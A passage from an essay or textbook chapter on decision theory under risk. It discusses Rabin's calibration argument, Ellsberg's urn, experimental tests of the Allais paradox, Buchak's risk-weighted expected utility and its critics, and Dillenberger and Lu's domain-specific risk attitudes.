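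Stefánsson and Bradley argue that the difference between the gambler and the collector is real, even if nobody can tell by introspection exactly how much a third copy is worth to him. The gambler doesn't need an exact figure to know that he has no use for more copies. We would also expect his other choices to fit this. He would accept favourable bets on money and pay next to nothing for a second copy, while the collector would do the opposite.

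A curved utility function, then, correctly explains the gambler's case, but the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that it can't explain many ordinary refusals to gamble. Suppose a woman would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever her wealth. This seems prudent. But if she maximises expected utility and extra money never becomes more valuable to her as she gets richer, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, even a billion dollars.

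To prove this, let *r* be the utility she would lose if she lost $100 now. Since she refuses the bet, gaining $110 can add at most *r*. If she had that $110, she would refuse the bet again, so a second $110 can add at most as much as the last $100 she would then own. That $100 is the upper part of the first $110, where each dollar is worth least, so it is worth at most 10/11 of *r*. By the same argument, each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 of the one before. However much she wins, she gains at most

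$$r\left(1 + \tfrac{10}{11} + \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2 + \dots\right) = 11r.$$

Now consider losses. The first $100 costs her *r*, and the second costs her at least as much. With $200 gone she would still refuse the bet, so losing a third $100 must be at least as bad as winning $110 would be good. At that lower level of wealth, $110 is worth at least 1.1*r*. So the cost of losing $100 rises by at least a tenth for every $200 she has already lost, and losing $1,000 costs her at least

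$$2r\left(1 + 1.1 + 1.1^2 + 1.1^3 + 1.1^4\right) \approx 12.2r.$$

This is more than 11*r*, so no prize is large enough to make up for an even chance of losing $1,000.

Rabin also has versions of the argument that don't assume she would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, including as a billionaire. In one that Stefánsson reports, a risk-averse person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $125 whenever she has up to $300,000. Expected-utility theory then implies that if she has no more than $290,000, she must refuse an even chance of losing $20,000 or gaining 540 quintillion dollars.

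We can take this as an argument against the theory or against refusing small bets. Paul Samuelson had made a related observation in 1963. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200 at any level of wealth she might reach. Then she must also turn down a package of a hundred such bets, because she would rather skip the last bet however the first 99 had gone, and the same reasoning then applies to the 99th, and so on. But the average gain from the package is $5,000, and the chance of losing any money on it is about 1 in 2,300. This suggests to me that someone who expects many small favourable bets in her life has good reason to accept them.

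Rabin suggested loss aversion to explain what people actually do. People judge gains and losses from where they stand now, and losses weigh more. If a dollar lost counts twice as much as a dollar gained, the woman refuses to risk $100 for $110 but will risk $1,000 for anything above $2,000. She still averages numbers attached to outcomes, but the outcomes are now changes in her wealth rather than her final wealth. The disadvantage is that she may value the same final wealth differently depending on where she started.

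Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to non-expected-utility theories in general, so giving up Independence is not enough to escape the problem. Rabin's result therefore gives us much less reason than Allais's choices do to single out that axiom.

### Ellsberg's urn

In all these cases the agent knows the probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg's problem of 1961 concerns probabilities she doesn't know. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the agent chooses between the first two bets below and then between the last two:

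| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people seem to prefer "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Both times they pick the bet with a known chance of winning, which is one third in the first choice and two thirds in the second.

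If they maximise expected utility and prefer $100 to nothing, the first preference means that they consider red more probable than black. From the second we get

$$P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow}),$$

so they also consider black more probable than red. No probabilities fit both answers. The answers also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two choices differ only in what the bets pay if the ball is yellow, and within each choice both bets pay the same on yellow.

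A tennis example makes the usual answers look more sensible. A woman knows that the players in one match are very evenly matched, and she knows nothing about the players in another. If she has to give a single probability that a given player will win, it should be one half in both matches, since her information doesn't favour either player. Still, it seems rational for her to bet on the first match and not on the second.

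Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on an axiomatic footing in 1989, allows for this. The agent has a set 𝒬 of probability functions, all those compatible with what she knows. She calculates an act's expected utility with each of them and values the act at the lowest result:

$$V(f) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{Q}} \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

For the urn, 𝒬 contains every probability function that gives red one third. If we set *u*($100) = 1 and *u*($0) = 0, the bets have these values:

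| Bet | Lowest expected utility | Case in which it is lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | the same in every case |
| Black | 0 | no black balls |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | no yellow balls |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | the same in every case |

The agent prefers betting on "red" to betting on "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as people usually do. She has no single probability function, but her utility function stays the same throughout. So even if Ellsberg's choices are rational, they don't show that she needs more than one utility function.

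Maxmin expected utility still rules out Allais's choices. In those choices, the agent knows all the probabilities, so 𝒬 has only one member and the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility. Someone who thinks both sets of answers are rational needs a further change to the theory.

The rule is also very pessimistic. An agent who follows it would choose one cent for certain over a bet that pays $100 if the ball is black, because there might be no black balls, even though there could be 60. A milder rule takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities. It yields the usual answers as long as the highest gets less than half the weight, and it favors the cent only if that weight is tiny.

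### How robust is the evidence?

Allais asked about very large hypothetical sums. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, examined data from 81 experiments in 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is "a fragile empirical finding". It is likely to appear when the payoffs are high and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters present the lotteries as simple probability distributions rather than in compound form. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reviewed 143 versions of the common ratio problem from 39 articles, with 14,909 observations, and also found that the result depends systematically on the experimental design.

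Careless choices could also imitate a common ratio effect. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the sure $3,000 to the 80% chance of $4,000 and maximises expected utility, but people sometimes choose wrongly, and more often when the options are close in value. The second choice divides the chances of winning by four, which also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so people make more mistakes. If 80% of people choose the safer option in the first choice and the errors follow a normal distribution, only about 58% will do so in the second. Many people then seem to have switched, though nobody's preferences violate Independence. But such errors only pull the share towards one half, so they can't explain a majority switching from the safer option to the riskier one. They also don't explain Allais's original problem, where the difference in expected utility is the same in both choices.

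To get around this, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, used valuations, in which participants state the prize that would make one lottery exactly as good as another. They found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference among 900 people online. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuation tests are themselves biased. They propose a stricter test based on choices, apply it to existing data, and report that the common ratio effect "remains highly prevalent".

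The 2026 study by McGranaghan and colleagues suggests that part of the disagreement is about which lotteries to use. They recruited 2,102 people online and tested 20 combinations of probabilities, whereas most earlier work had stayed close to the classic examples. Both of Allais's effects appeared near the classic numbers. Over much of the range, however, the effect from his million-dollar problem reversed, and people were more willing to gamble when the alternative was a sure sum than when they would probably win nothing either way. People also tended to prefer a chance mixture of a sure sum and a lottery to either one alone, whereas in expected-utility theory the value of a mixture always lies between the values of its parts.

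Allais's pattern is less general than textbooks suggest, but this doesn't support Independence, because the reversed pattern violates the axiom too. The results also conflict with the leading alternatives to expected utility. The most common combination of attitudes accounted for only 15% of observations, so no single rival theory is likely to describe everyone.

### Which axioms do people break most?

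Allais-type experiments test Independence on the assumption that the other axioms hold. In *Ever since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested the axioms together. Each of 168 students made 50 investment decisions, each time dividing a budget among three securities with different prices. One of three equally likely states would occur, and each security paid out in only one of them.

Dembo and colleagues first asked whether a student's choices could come from maximising any utility function over portfolios. This is impossible if, for example, she bought one portfolio when a second was cheaper, and the second when the first was cheaper. They then asked whether her choices also respected dominance, the principle that we should prefer better chances of higher payoffs. Since the states are equally likely, a student who buys more of an expensive security than of a cheap one violates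 dominance. She could swap the two amounts and have the same chances of the same payoffs for less money. Finally, they asked whether her choices fitted expected utility.

Hardly anyone is perfectly consistent over 50 decisions, so each student received a score for each test. A score of 0.95 means, roughly, that a student wasted up to 5% of her budget through inconsistency. On the first test, 63.1% of students scored above 0.95. Adding dominance reduced this to 28.0%, and requiring expected utility reduced it to 16.1%. The average shortfall from a perfect score was 12.5% of the budget on the dominance test, and requiring expected utility added only another 2.3 percentage points. For 85.1% of students, the shortfall on the dominance test was larger than the amount expected utility added.

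The ease of the last test doesn't fully explain this result, because only about a fifth of simulated people who respected dominance but otherwise chose at random scored above 0.9 for expected utility. Theories that give up Independence but keep dominance can therefore explain little more of these students' behaviour than expected utility does. But every state had a probability of one third and the sums were small. Nobody had to weigh a 1% risk of nothing against a sure million, so we can learn little from the experiment about the cases in which Allais's choices are most attractive.

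In *Ever since Ellsberg*, the same economists, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), studied unknown probabilities. They used data from 154 people who had faced similar decisions but knew the probability of only one state, which was one third, as with the red balls. Their choices were about as consistent with expected utility as those in the first experiment, and 28.6% of people scored above 0.9. But 68.2% reached that level on a weaker test that allows for several probability functions. A rule that weighs the worst and best cases fitted better than any rule based on dominance with equal probabilities for 42.9% of people, while the reverse was true for 44.8%. So theories with several probability functions can explain more here than theories without Independence could in the first experiment, though they don't fit everyone.

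### Do people stand by their choices?

Frequent violations of an axiom show that a theory describes people badly, but they don't show that the violations are rational. Dembo and colleagues found that people violate dominance, yet hardly anyone thinks it rational to pay more for the same chances. Whether people consider a violation a mistake once they notice it, as Savage did with his own, is more useful evidence about rationality.

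Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested six axioms on 110 people in a laboratory, most of them students. They presented the axioms as rules about coloured circles that stood for unspecified lotteries. Participants could let a rule choose for them or choose for themselves, and either decision could affect their pay. About 85% adopted any given axiom, and 83% adopted Independence. To check that people weren't just agreeing with everything, the experimenters included the opposite of each axiom, and only about 10% adopted those.

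The participants then chose between actual lotteries. Of those who had adopted Independence, 75% violated it at least once. The experimenters showed each person the rule next to the choices that broke it. She could change her choices, drop the rule, or leave the conflict as it was:

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
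| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of Independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |

(In the remaining cases, people did both or made changes that still broke the rule.)

For Transitivity, most people reacted as Savage did. For Independence, only a third did, and the pattern was not significantly different from the one for the opposite rule, which was designed to be unappealing. In a follow-up with 500 people online, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases for both Independence and its opposite. They dropped the rule in 24% of cases for Independence and 22% for its opposite. The overall figure of 47% is therefore not evidence that people regard Allais-type choices as errors.

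But we can't conclude that participants reject Independence on reflection either. They were just as reluctant to correct violations of dominance, although 90% had adopted it. Both rules involve comparing whole probability distributions, and Nielsen and Rehbeck can't say whether people had different preferences about such rules or found it harder to see why their choices broke them. Fatigue may also have contributed, since people tended to leave more conflicts unresolved towards the end.

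The online study included a test of whether people stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer. Among those who scored below average, 36% changed their choices to fit Independence and 17% dropped the axiom. Among those who scored above average, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the axiom. If violating Independence were a plain error in reasoning, we might have expected the better reasoners to favour the axiom more strongly.

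The experiment recorded whether people dropped the rule or changed their choices, but not whether they had good reasons, so it doesn't show that either response is correct. People adopted the rule when the circles could have stood for any lotteries, before they had seen what it would require them to give up in a particular case. Someone who later drops the rule may have found a counterexample, or she may not want to admit a mistake. Someone who changes her choices may have seen an error in them, or she may be deferring to a rule that sounds logical.

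## Can attitude to risk be a third ingredient beside belief and desire?

Someone who stands by Allais's choices after seeing which axiom they break needs a rule to replace expected utility. She might keep her utilities and change how much each probability counts, for example by squaring it. But suppose a coin toss pays $100 on heads and $101 on tails, and she values every dollar the same. Squaring turns each chance of one half into a weight of one quarter, so the toss scores ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 101 = 50.25. She would then absurdly prefer a certain $60 to a toss that pays at least $100.

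### Weighting improvements instead of outcomes

The economist John Quiggin published a theory in 1982 that avoids this problem. The agent lists the outcomes from worst to best and counts the worst in full, because she is sure to do at least that well. For each better outcome, she then adds its improvement over the one before, multiplied by a weight that depends on her probability of getting that outcome or a better one. For the toss, she counts $100 in full and adds a quarter of the extra dollar, for a total of $100.25. Economists call such theories rank-dependent, because the weight of an outcome depends on its place in the ranking.

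Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility has the same structure. If an act *f* has outcomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, ranked from worst to best, its value is

$$REU(f) = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least } x_i)\big)\,\big[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\big].$$

The new element, the risk function *r*, assigns each probability a weight between 0 and 1. The weight never falls as the probability rises, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. Take a gamble that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼, and let utility equal dollars. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives 1 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 2, the ordinary average. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², it gives 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = 1.375.

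With this second risk function, Bob's coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth $25 to him, although he values the second $50 as much as the first. Alice, who only needs a bus ticket, has a curved utility function and no special attitude to risk. The cautious walker, who judges options by their worst outcome, also fits the formula. Her *r* is 0 for every probability below 1, so she gives no weight to improvements she can't be sure of, even if they have no downside. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran has developed a version with unlimited weights, in which an agent can give priority to the worst case and still prefer a better chance of a better prize.

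In *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of the same name, Ahmed illustrates how much an outcome's rank matters. Someone like Bob values a toss that wins or loses $1 at −1 + ¼ × 2 = −0.50, so he would pay up to 50 cents to avoid it. To make him indifferent to taking the toss, we would have to add 67 cents to the losing outcome or $2 to the winning one.

### Allais's choices

Give nothing, $1 million and $5 million the utilities 0, 1 and 2, and let *r*(*p*) = *p*². Allais's four options then have these values:

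| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| B: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million | 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| C: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| D: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 |

So the agent prefers A to B and D to C, as many people do. The exact utilities don't matter much. If $1 million has a utility of 1, she prefers D to C if the utility of $5 million is above *r*(0.11)/*r*(0.10), which is 1.21, and A to B if that utility is below 1 + [1 − *r*(0.99)]/*r*(0.10), which is 2.99. Under expected utility, both limits are 1.1, so no utilities fit both preferences.

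Under the risk function, the weight added by one percentage point of probability depends on the starting probability. Going from a 99% chance to certainty adds 0.0199 to the weight, while going from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021. People who choose A and D weigh the risk of getting nothing in this way.

Buchak's rule also handles the small bets in Rabin's argument. Suppose a woman values every dollar the same and gives a chance of one half a weight of 0.47. She refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, since −100 + 0.47 × 210 = −1.30. But she will risk $1,000 at the same odds for any prize above about $1,128, so her caution about small sums doesn't force her to refuse bets with enormous prizes.

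### The weakened axiom

Buchak locates her disagreement with expected-utility theory in an axiom about trade-offs, which does the work that Independence and the sure-thing principle did in the earlier theorems. Consider four pairs of gambles on a fair coin, and someone who values every dollar the same and gives a chance of one half a weight of one third:

| First gamble (heads, tails) | Value | Second gamble (heads, tails) | Value |
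|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $150 | 56.67 | $0, $170 | 56.67 |
| $110, $150 | 123.33 | $100, $170 | 123.33 |
| $10, $50 | 23.33 | $0, $70 | 23.33 |
| $110, $50 | 70 | $100, $70 | 80 |

In every row, the first gamble pays $10 more on heads and $20 less on tails. She is indifferent in the first three rows but prefers the second gamble in the last. An expected-utility theorist would call this inconsistent. In the first two rows, going from $0 to $10 and going from $100 to $110 make up for the same loss on tails, so the two gains must add equal utility. They should then also make up for the same loss in the last two rows.

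Buchak answers that in the last row the extra $10 improves the best case, while the $20 is taken from the worst case. She compares this to how we may approve of taking money from a rich person to help a poor one without approving of the reverse. She therefore keeps the axiom only for gambles whose payoffs rank the states in the same order, which economists call comonotonic. Allais's options are not all comonotonic. In the version with a hundred tickets, B pays less on ticket 1 than on tickets 12 to 100, while C pays more on ticket 1 than on those tickets.

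A second axiom, Strong Comparative Probability, rules out another explanation of the table, which is that a pessimist might consider heads less likely when a good prize depends on it. The axiom requires her to prefer betting on the same one of two events whatever the prizes are, so her beliefs about how likely the events are can't depend on the prizes.

Buchak's theorem shows that if preferences obey these and some more technical axioms, only one set of probabilities and one risk function fit them, and we can choose nothing about the utilities except their zero and unit. Quiggin took the probabilities as given. David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa's Choquet expected utility attaches weights directly to events, so a low weight for rain could reflect either a belief about the weather or an attitude to risk. Buchak's agent still has a single utility function, but no assignment of numbers to outcomes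 yields probability-weighted averages that match her preferences.

### A strategy or a desire?

The formula doesn't settle what *r* measures. On Buchak's account, two people may value money equally and agree on the odds, but disagree about whether to secure a moderate sum or take a small chance at a large one. Each needs a strategy for pursuing aims she can't be sure of achieving. Expected-utility theory prescribes the same strategy for everyone, whereas Buchak thinks people may choose their own, as they may choose their ends. She takes the risk function to represent a person's strategy, which is neither a belief about how things will go nor a desire for more or less risk.

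Stefánsson and Bradley object to separating attitudes to risk from desires so completely. They think these attitudes are desires about how chances are distributed, and they let the agent assign a desirability to chances as well as to prizes.

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, gives a reason to keep the three ingredients separate, although she is arguing there against Richard Pettigrew's attempt to redescribe her agents as expected-utility maximisers. Each ingredient has its own role in preferences. We learn about utilities from trade-offs within gambles that rank the states alike, about probabilities from which event the agent would rather bet on, and about the risk function from how much compensation she needs elsewhere when we make the best case worse. Merging two of them would give a quantity with no recognisable role.

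Both accounts may be right about different people. Suppose two people toss the coin and win $100. One dislikes having gambled, so she regrets the toss even though she won. The other, Bob, has no regrets, since he only thought beforehand that securing $50 was the better plan. The first person's attitude is a desire about what happens in her life. It is harder to say what Bob's desire would be about, and Buchak's theory fits his case best.

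### Gambles inside gambles

Bob's strategy has strange effects when one gamble is part of another. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², he prefers $26 to the toss for $100, which he values at $25. Now let a first coin decide whether he receives $200 or faces that choice, and ask him to pick a plan in advance:

| Plan | Possible results | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Take $26 if the first coin lands heads | ½ $26, ½ $200 | 26 + 0.5² × 174 = 69.50 |
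| Toss for $100 if the first coin lands heads | ¼ nothing, ¼ $100, ½ $200 | 0.75² × 100 + 0.5² × 100 = 81.25 |

He would rather have the $26 than the toss, yet he prefers the plan with the toss. Ahmed finds this pattern plainly irrational. If you prefer one lottery ticket to another, surely you should prefer a bet that gives you the first ticket on heads to a bet that gives you the second on heads, when both pay the same on tails.

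Buchak accepts this kind of reasoning only when we divide the possibilities as finely as we can. If both coins land heads, tossing pays $100, which beats the $26, so neither plan is better in every state. Ahmed replies that whatever makes the principle attractive for single states makes it just as attractive for groups of states. But applying it to groups comes close to assuming what Bob denies, that he should evaluate one part of a gamble without looking at the rest. Ahmed's further objection, about what Bob would pay to avoid learning how the first coin landed, belongs with Rachael Briggs's argument about sequences of choices.

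Bob also can't simplify his decisions in the usual way, by replacing a gamble with the amount he thinks it is worth. If he replaces the second toss with $25, the plan comes to 25 + 0.25 × 175 = 68.75 instead of 81.25. An expected-utility maximiser would get the same answer either way. Bob has to describe every outcome down to the things he values for their own sake before he applies the formula.

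### Is a million dollars ever a sure thing?

Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg use this requirement against Buchak's treatment of Allais. According to Buchak (2017) in *Replies to Commentators*, they argue that people value money for what it leads to, and that a million dollars can lead to almost anything. The winner may buy a house and make a lifelong friend next door, or find lead in the soil. Option A is therefore a gamble over whole futures, and Buchak's formula must apply to those futures.

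Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve of possible utilities. The curves have their centres at 0, 1 and 2 and share a standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain life is apart from the prize. We can work out what happens when *r*(*p*) = *p*², because a gamble's value is then what it would yield on average if we ran it twice, independently, and kept the worse result. (The chance that both runs reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does.)

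For option A, both runs come from the same bell curve, and the worse of the two is on average 0.56σ below the centre. For option B, this loss occurs only when both runs produce the same prize, which happens with probability 0.80. When the prizes differ, the worse prize almost always determines which run is worse, and the other variation in life averages out. Uncertainty about the future therefore lowers the value of A by 0.56σ and of B by only about 0.45σ. Since A was only 0.0099 ahead, B overtakes it once σ exceeds about 0.09. At σ = 0.2, A is worth 0.887 and B 0.900, while D is still better than C. Buchak's agent now chooses B and D, as an expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would.

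If the standard deviation (σ) were 0.09, winning a million would move someone up by eleven standard deviations, so she would have to be almost certain that no illness or disaster could cancel it out. Changing the risk function's exponent helps little. Thoma and Weisberg tried other exponents and found none that yields Allais's choices when σ is 0.2 or more. When σ is 0.1, the exponent must be between 2.05 and 2.9 to yield them.

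The first of Buchak's two replies is that the model should use better numbers. For most people, $5 million is probably worth less than twice as much as $1 million. If utility is the logarithm of total wealth, the ratio of the two values is below 2 for anyone who starts with less than about $340,000. The curves should also be skewed, because winning a million dollars makes a good life likely and leaves a long tail of worse ones, while winning nothing leaves a long tail of better ones. With a ratio of 1.3 and strongly skewed curves, she recovers Allais's choices with a spread of 0.17.

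This is less of an improvement than it seems. The 0.17 is the scale parameter of the skewed curve, and skewing a bell curve makes it narrower, so the standard deviation is about 0.106, hardly more than the 0.1 that Thoma and Weisberg consider implausible. Someone with these expectations thinks there is about a one in three million chance that life with the million will turn out no better than her average prospects without it.

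Buchak's second reply is that people take the thought experiment at face value, as they should. Someone who worries that the million might ruin her hasn't accepted the set-up, just like someone who answers a question about a runaway trolley by proposing to jump onto the track herself. People also make Allais-type choices about health, which they value for its own sake. If they really face the simple choice, their reasoning is sound and the theory captures it, and if they face the complicated one, they are misapplying reasoning that is still good where it applies.

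We don't know how many people reason this way. James Joyce attributes Allais's choices to loss aversion combined with a tendency to let the description of a problem determine what counts as a loss, and Buchak agrees that this combination is irrational. She cites an early study by MacCrimmon (1968) in which 40% of participants made Allais's choices, but 80% picked the argument for those choices as the more logical one. In a second version, only half picked it. Oliver (2003) asked 38 people about health outcomes, and 14 made choices like Allais's. Of the seven who gave reasons for both choices, two gave reasons that fit a rank-dependent theory, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's account, and three mixed the two.

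On the second reply, Allais's problem is still evidence about what can count as a good reason, but the theory loses much of its practical interest. Buchak set out to defend ordinary cautious people, whose futures are always uncertain for reasons besides the gamble they are considering. For example, the woman who refuses to risk $100 for $110 may have future wealth that already varies smoothly over many thousands of dollars. The bet would then hardly ever change which of her possible futures are the bad ones, so Buchak's formula values it at close to its average of $5 and implies that she should accept it.

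### Are risk-weighted values bad estimates?

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues against the formula more directly. He uses the argument discussed earlier under realism about utility, that we should be guided by our best estimates of utility and that these are expected utilities. In his blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality II* (2014), he supports the first claim with the example of someone who wants only wine. If she estimates that the left of two bottles holds more, it would be irrational for her not to prefer it.

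Buchak illustrates de Finetti's result, on which the rest of the argument depends, with bets on a fair coin that pay 100 units of utility for a correct guess and nothing otherwise, or 50 for not betting. An expected-utility maximiser values each bet at 50. Someone like Bob, with *r*(*p*) = *p*², values each at 25. If the coin lands heads, these are their squared errors:

| Item estimated | True value | Error of the expected-utility maximiser | Bob's error |
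|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 100 | 50² = 2,500 | 75² = 5,625 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 50² = 2,500 | 25² = 625 |
| Don't bet | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Probabilities of heads and tails | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 5,000.5 | 6,250.5 |

If the coin lands tails, the first two rows swap and the totals stay the same. Taken together, Bob's estimates are therefore worse however the coin lands. But he doesn't choose an option that another would beat in every case, since he only declines to bet. For a bet that loses, his estimate is the more accurate one.

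The result depends on squaring the errors, because the unsquared errors add up to 100 for both. Buchak objects that any such sum treats all errors alike. Bob cares more about accuracy when the result is bad than when it is good, so he would weight the errors differently. She also denies that the value of an act needs to estimate anything. In her view, it ranks the act as a means to the agent's ends, and whether the average gives the right ranking is the point in dispute. She concedes, however, that we can no longer see her agent as trying to estimate accurately what each act is worth, unless accuracy itself depends on how good the result is.

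The argument has another weakness, which appears if we remove the bet on tails. The expected-utility maximiser's estimates are no longer more accurate in every case, since Bob's are better if the coin lands tails. Pettigrew's theorem still guarantees that some set of expected utilities beats Bob's in both cases, but that set has to be based on probabilities different from his. For example, one such set gives heads a probability of 0.25005 and values the bet at 25.005. Bob could therefore be certain of improving his accuracy by believing that a fair coin lands heads about a quarter of the time. Pettigrew can answer that the theorem only shows that Bob's combination of values and probabilities is flawed, not how he should fix it. Still, we would hardly advise Bob to make that change, which casts doubt on whether he should care about the accuracy of his values.

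The wine example also doesn't establish that we should always follow our estimates. Suppose the left bottle certainly holds half a litre, and the right one is equally likely to be empty or to hold 1.1 litres. The best estimate for the right bottle is 0.55 litres, but someone who takes the left one isn't obviously confused. The original example persuades us because we don't imagine that one estimate covers a much wider range of possibilities than the other.

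### Letting a coin decide

Bob is indifferent between $25 and the toss for $100. Suppose another coin toss determines which of the two he gets. He then has a ¼ chance of nothing, a ½ chance of $25 and a ¼ chance of $100, which he values at 0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = 18.75. So he would pay up to $6.25 to avoid tossing a coin between two options he considers equally good.

He violates Betweenness, the axiom that requires indifference to such a mixture. In *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024), Bottomley and Williamson defend it as a requirement of rationality and count its violation against Buchak's theory. The axiom is much weaker than Independence, because it concerns only mixtures of two lotteries with each other, not with a third. Any risk function that, like *p*², gets steeper as the probability rises leads to dislike of these mixtures or indifference to them. McGranaghan and colleagues found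 in experiments that people tend to *like* mixtures of a sure sum and a lottery, which is the opposite of what such risk functions imply.

Several theories keep Betweenness while giving up Independence. One is weighted utility, which let Clara give a double weight to having no seat. Another is Faruk Gul's disappointment aversion, which he published in 1991. It compares each outcome with the value of the lottery itself. Outcomes that are no better than this value count 1 + β times as much as the others, where β measures the agent's aversion to disappointment. For a toss between $100 and nothing, with β = 1 and utility equal to dollars, the value *v* satisfies

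$$v = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 100 + 2 \times \tfrac12 \times 0}{\tfrac12 + 2 \times \tfrac12} \approx 33.33.$$

If a coin now decides between the toss and $33.33 for certain, the mixture is still worth $33.33. The theory also allows Allais's choices. With β = 1 and utilities of 0, 1 and 1.15 for the three prizes, A is worth more than B (1 against 0.995) and D is worth more than C (0.061 against 0.058).

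Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, describes the family geometrically. If we draw lotteries over three prizes as points in a triangle and join those that an agent finds equally good, expected utility gives straight parallel lines. Betweenness keeps the lines straight but lets their slopes differ. Lin also asks whether data on how often people choose each option could show how attitudes vary across a population. Such data determine the distribution of attitudes uniquely for disappointment aversion. For weighted utility, they do so with three prizes but not with four or more.

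Bottomley and Williamson also object that neither expected utility nor Buchak's rule allows attitudes to risk that depend on the stakes. Someone may be happy to gamble with pocket money but very cautious with her house. Buchak's agent can have a utility function that curves more for large losses, but her risk function gives a 50% chance the same weight whether ten dollars or a home is at stake.

### One attitude to risk or several?

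Attitudes to risk may also depend on what kind of thing is at stake. In *Pure Risk*, Dillenberger and Lu (2026) imagine a man who finds a holiday in Rome exactly as good as $3,000, New York as good as $2,950 and Barcelona as good as $2,800. He is risk-neutral about money, so an even chance of $3,000 or $2,800 is worth $2,900 to him. Yet he prefers an even chance of Rome or Barcelona to New York for certain, because he doesn't mind being surprised about which city he visits.

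Expected utility can't represent him, because it lets us exchange any two outcomes with the same utility. Rank-dependent theories and disappointment aversion, in their natural extensions to prizes other than money, allow the same exchange. Dillenberger and Lu give it up. They sort the prizes into domains *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on, and value a lottery *p* at

$$V(p) = \sum_i p(D_i)\,\phi_i^{-1}\Big(\sum_{x \in D_i} q_i(x)\,\phi_i(u(x))\Big),$$

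where *p*(*D*ᵢ) is the chance that the prize comes from domain *i*, and *q*ᵢ(*x*) is the chance of prize *x* if it does. The function φᵢ represents the attitude to risk in that domain. Inside each domain, the agent maximises the expectation of φᵢ(*u*). The inverse function then converts the result back to the common scale *u*, so that he can average across domains.

If $2,800 is at 0 and $3,000 is at 1, New York is at 0.75. If φ is a straight line for money and the fourth power for cities, the lottery over the two cities is worth the fourth root of ½, or about 0.84. That is equivalent to $2,968, more than New York is worth. The domains need not follow obvious categories. The same man may treat holidays in the mountains exactly as he treats money. Dillenberger and Lu prove that, apart from some exceptional cases, his choices reveal which prizes he groups together.

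They point to studies of insurance in which people's attitudes in one market only partly predicted their attitudes in another. Those studies didn't separate attitudes to risk from the utility of the outcomes, so they don't establish the new model. The model also can't explain Allais's choices if all the prizes belong to one domain, because it keeps expected utility within each domain, though Dillenberger and Lu suggest relaxing this. If they are right about the man and his holidays, he has one utility function for prizes he is sure to get but at least two attitudes to risk. Buchak's single risk function is then too simple, and we can't predict how he will gamble with a prize from its utility alone.

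## Can the risk an act carries be part of its outcome?

Buchak leaves the outcomes as they are and changes the formula that combines them, whereas Weirich keeps the ordinary average of utilities but counts the risk of an act as part of every world that the act might produce. If the agent dislikes running that risk, each of these worlds is worse for her, including those in which she wins. The outcomes then include everything she cares about, so Weirich sees no need for a risk function or any other correction.

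Suppose that Nora, the person who regretted her coin toss even though she won, values every dollar at 1 and the risk of tossing a fair coin for $100 or nothing at −10. The toss is then worth ½ × (0 − 10) + ½ × (100 − 10) = 40 to her, so she prefers $50 for certain.

### Two kinds of risk

In *Rational Responses to Risks*, Weirich (2020) distinguishes the chance of a bad event, such as a burst pipe, from the volatility of an act, which depends on how widely its possible outcomes differ. Nora's toss is volatile even though its worst outcome would leave her where she is.

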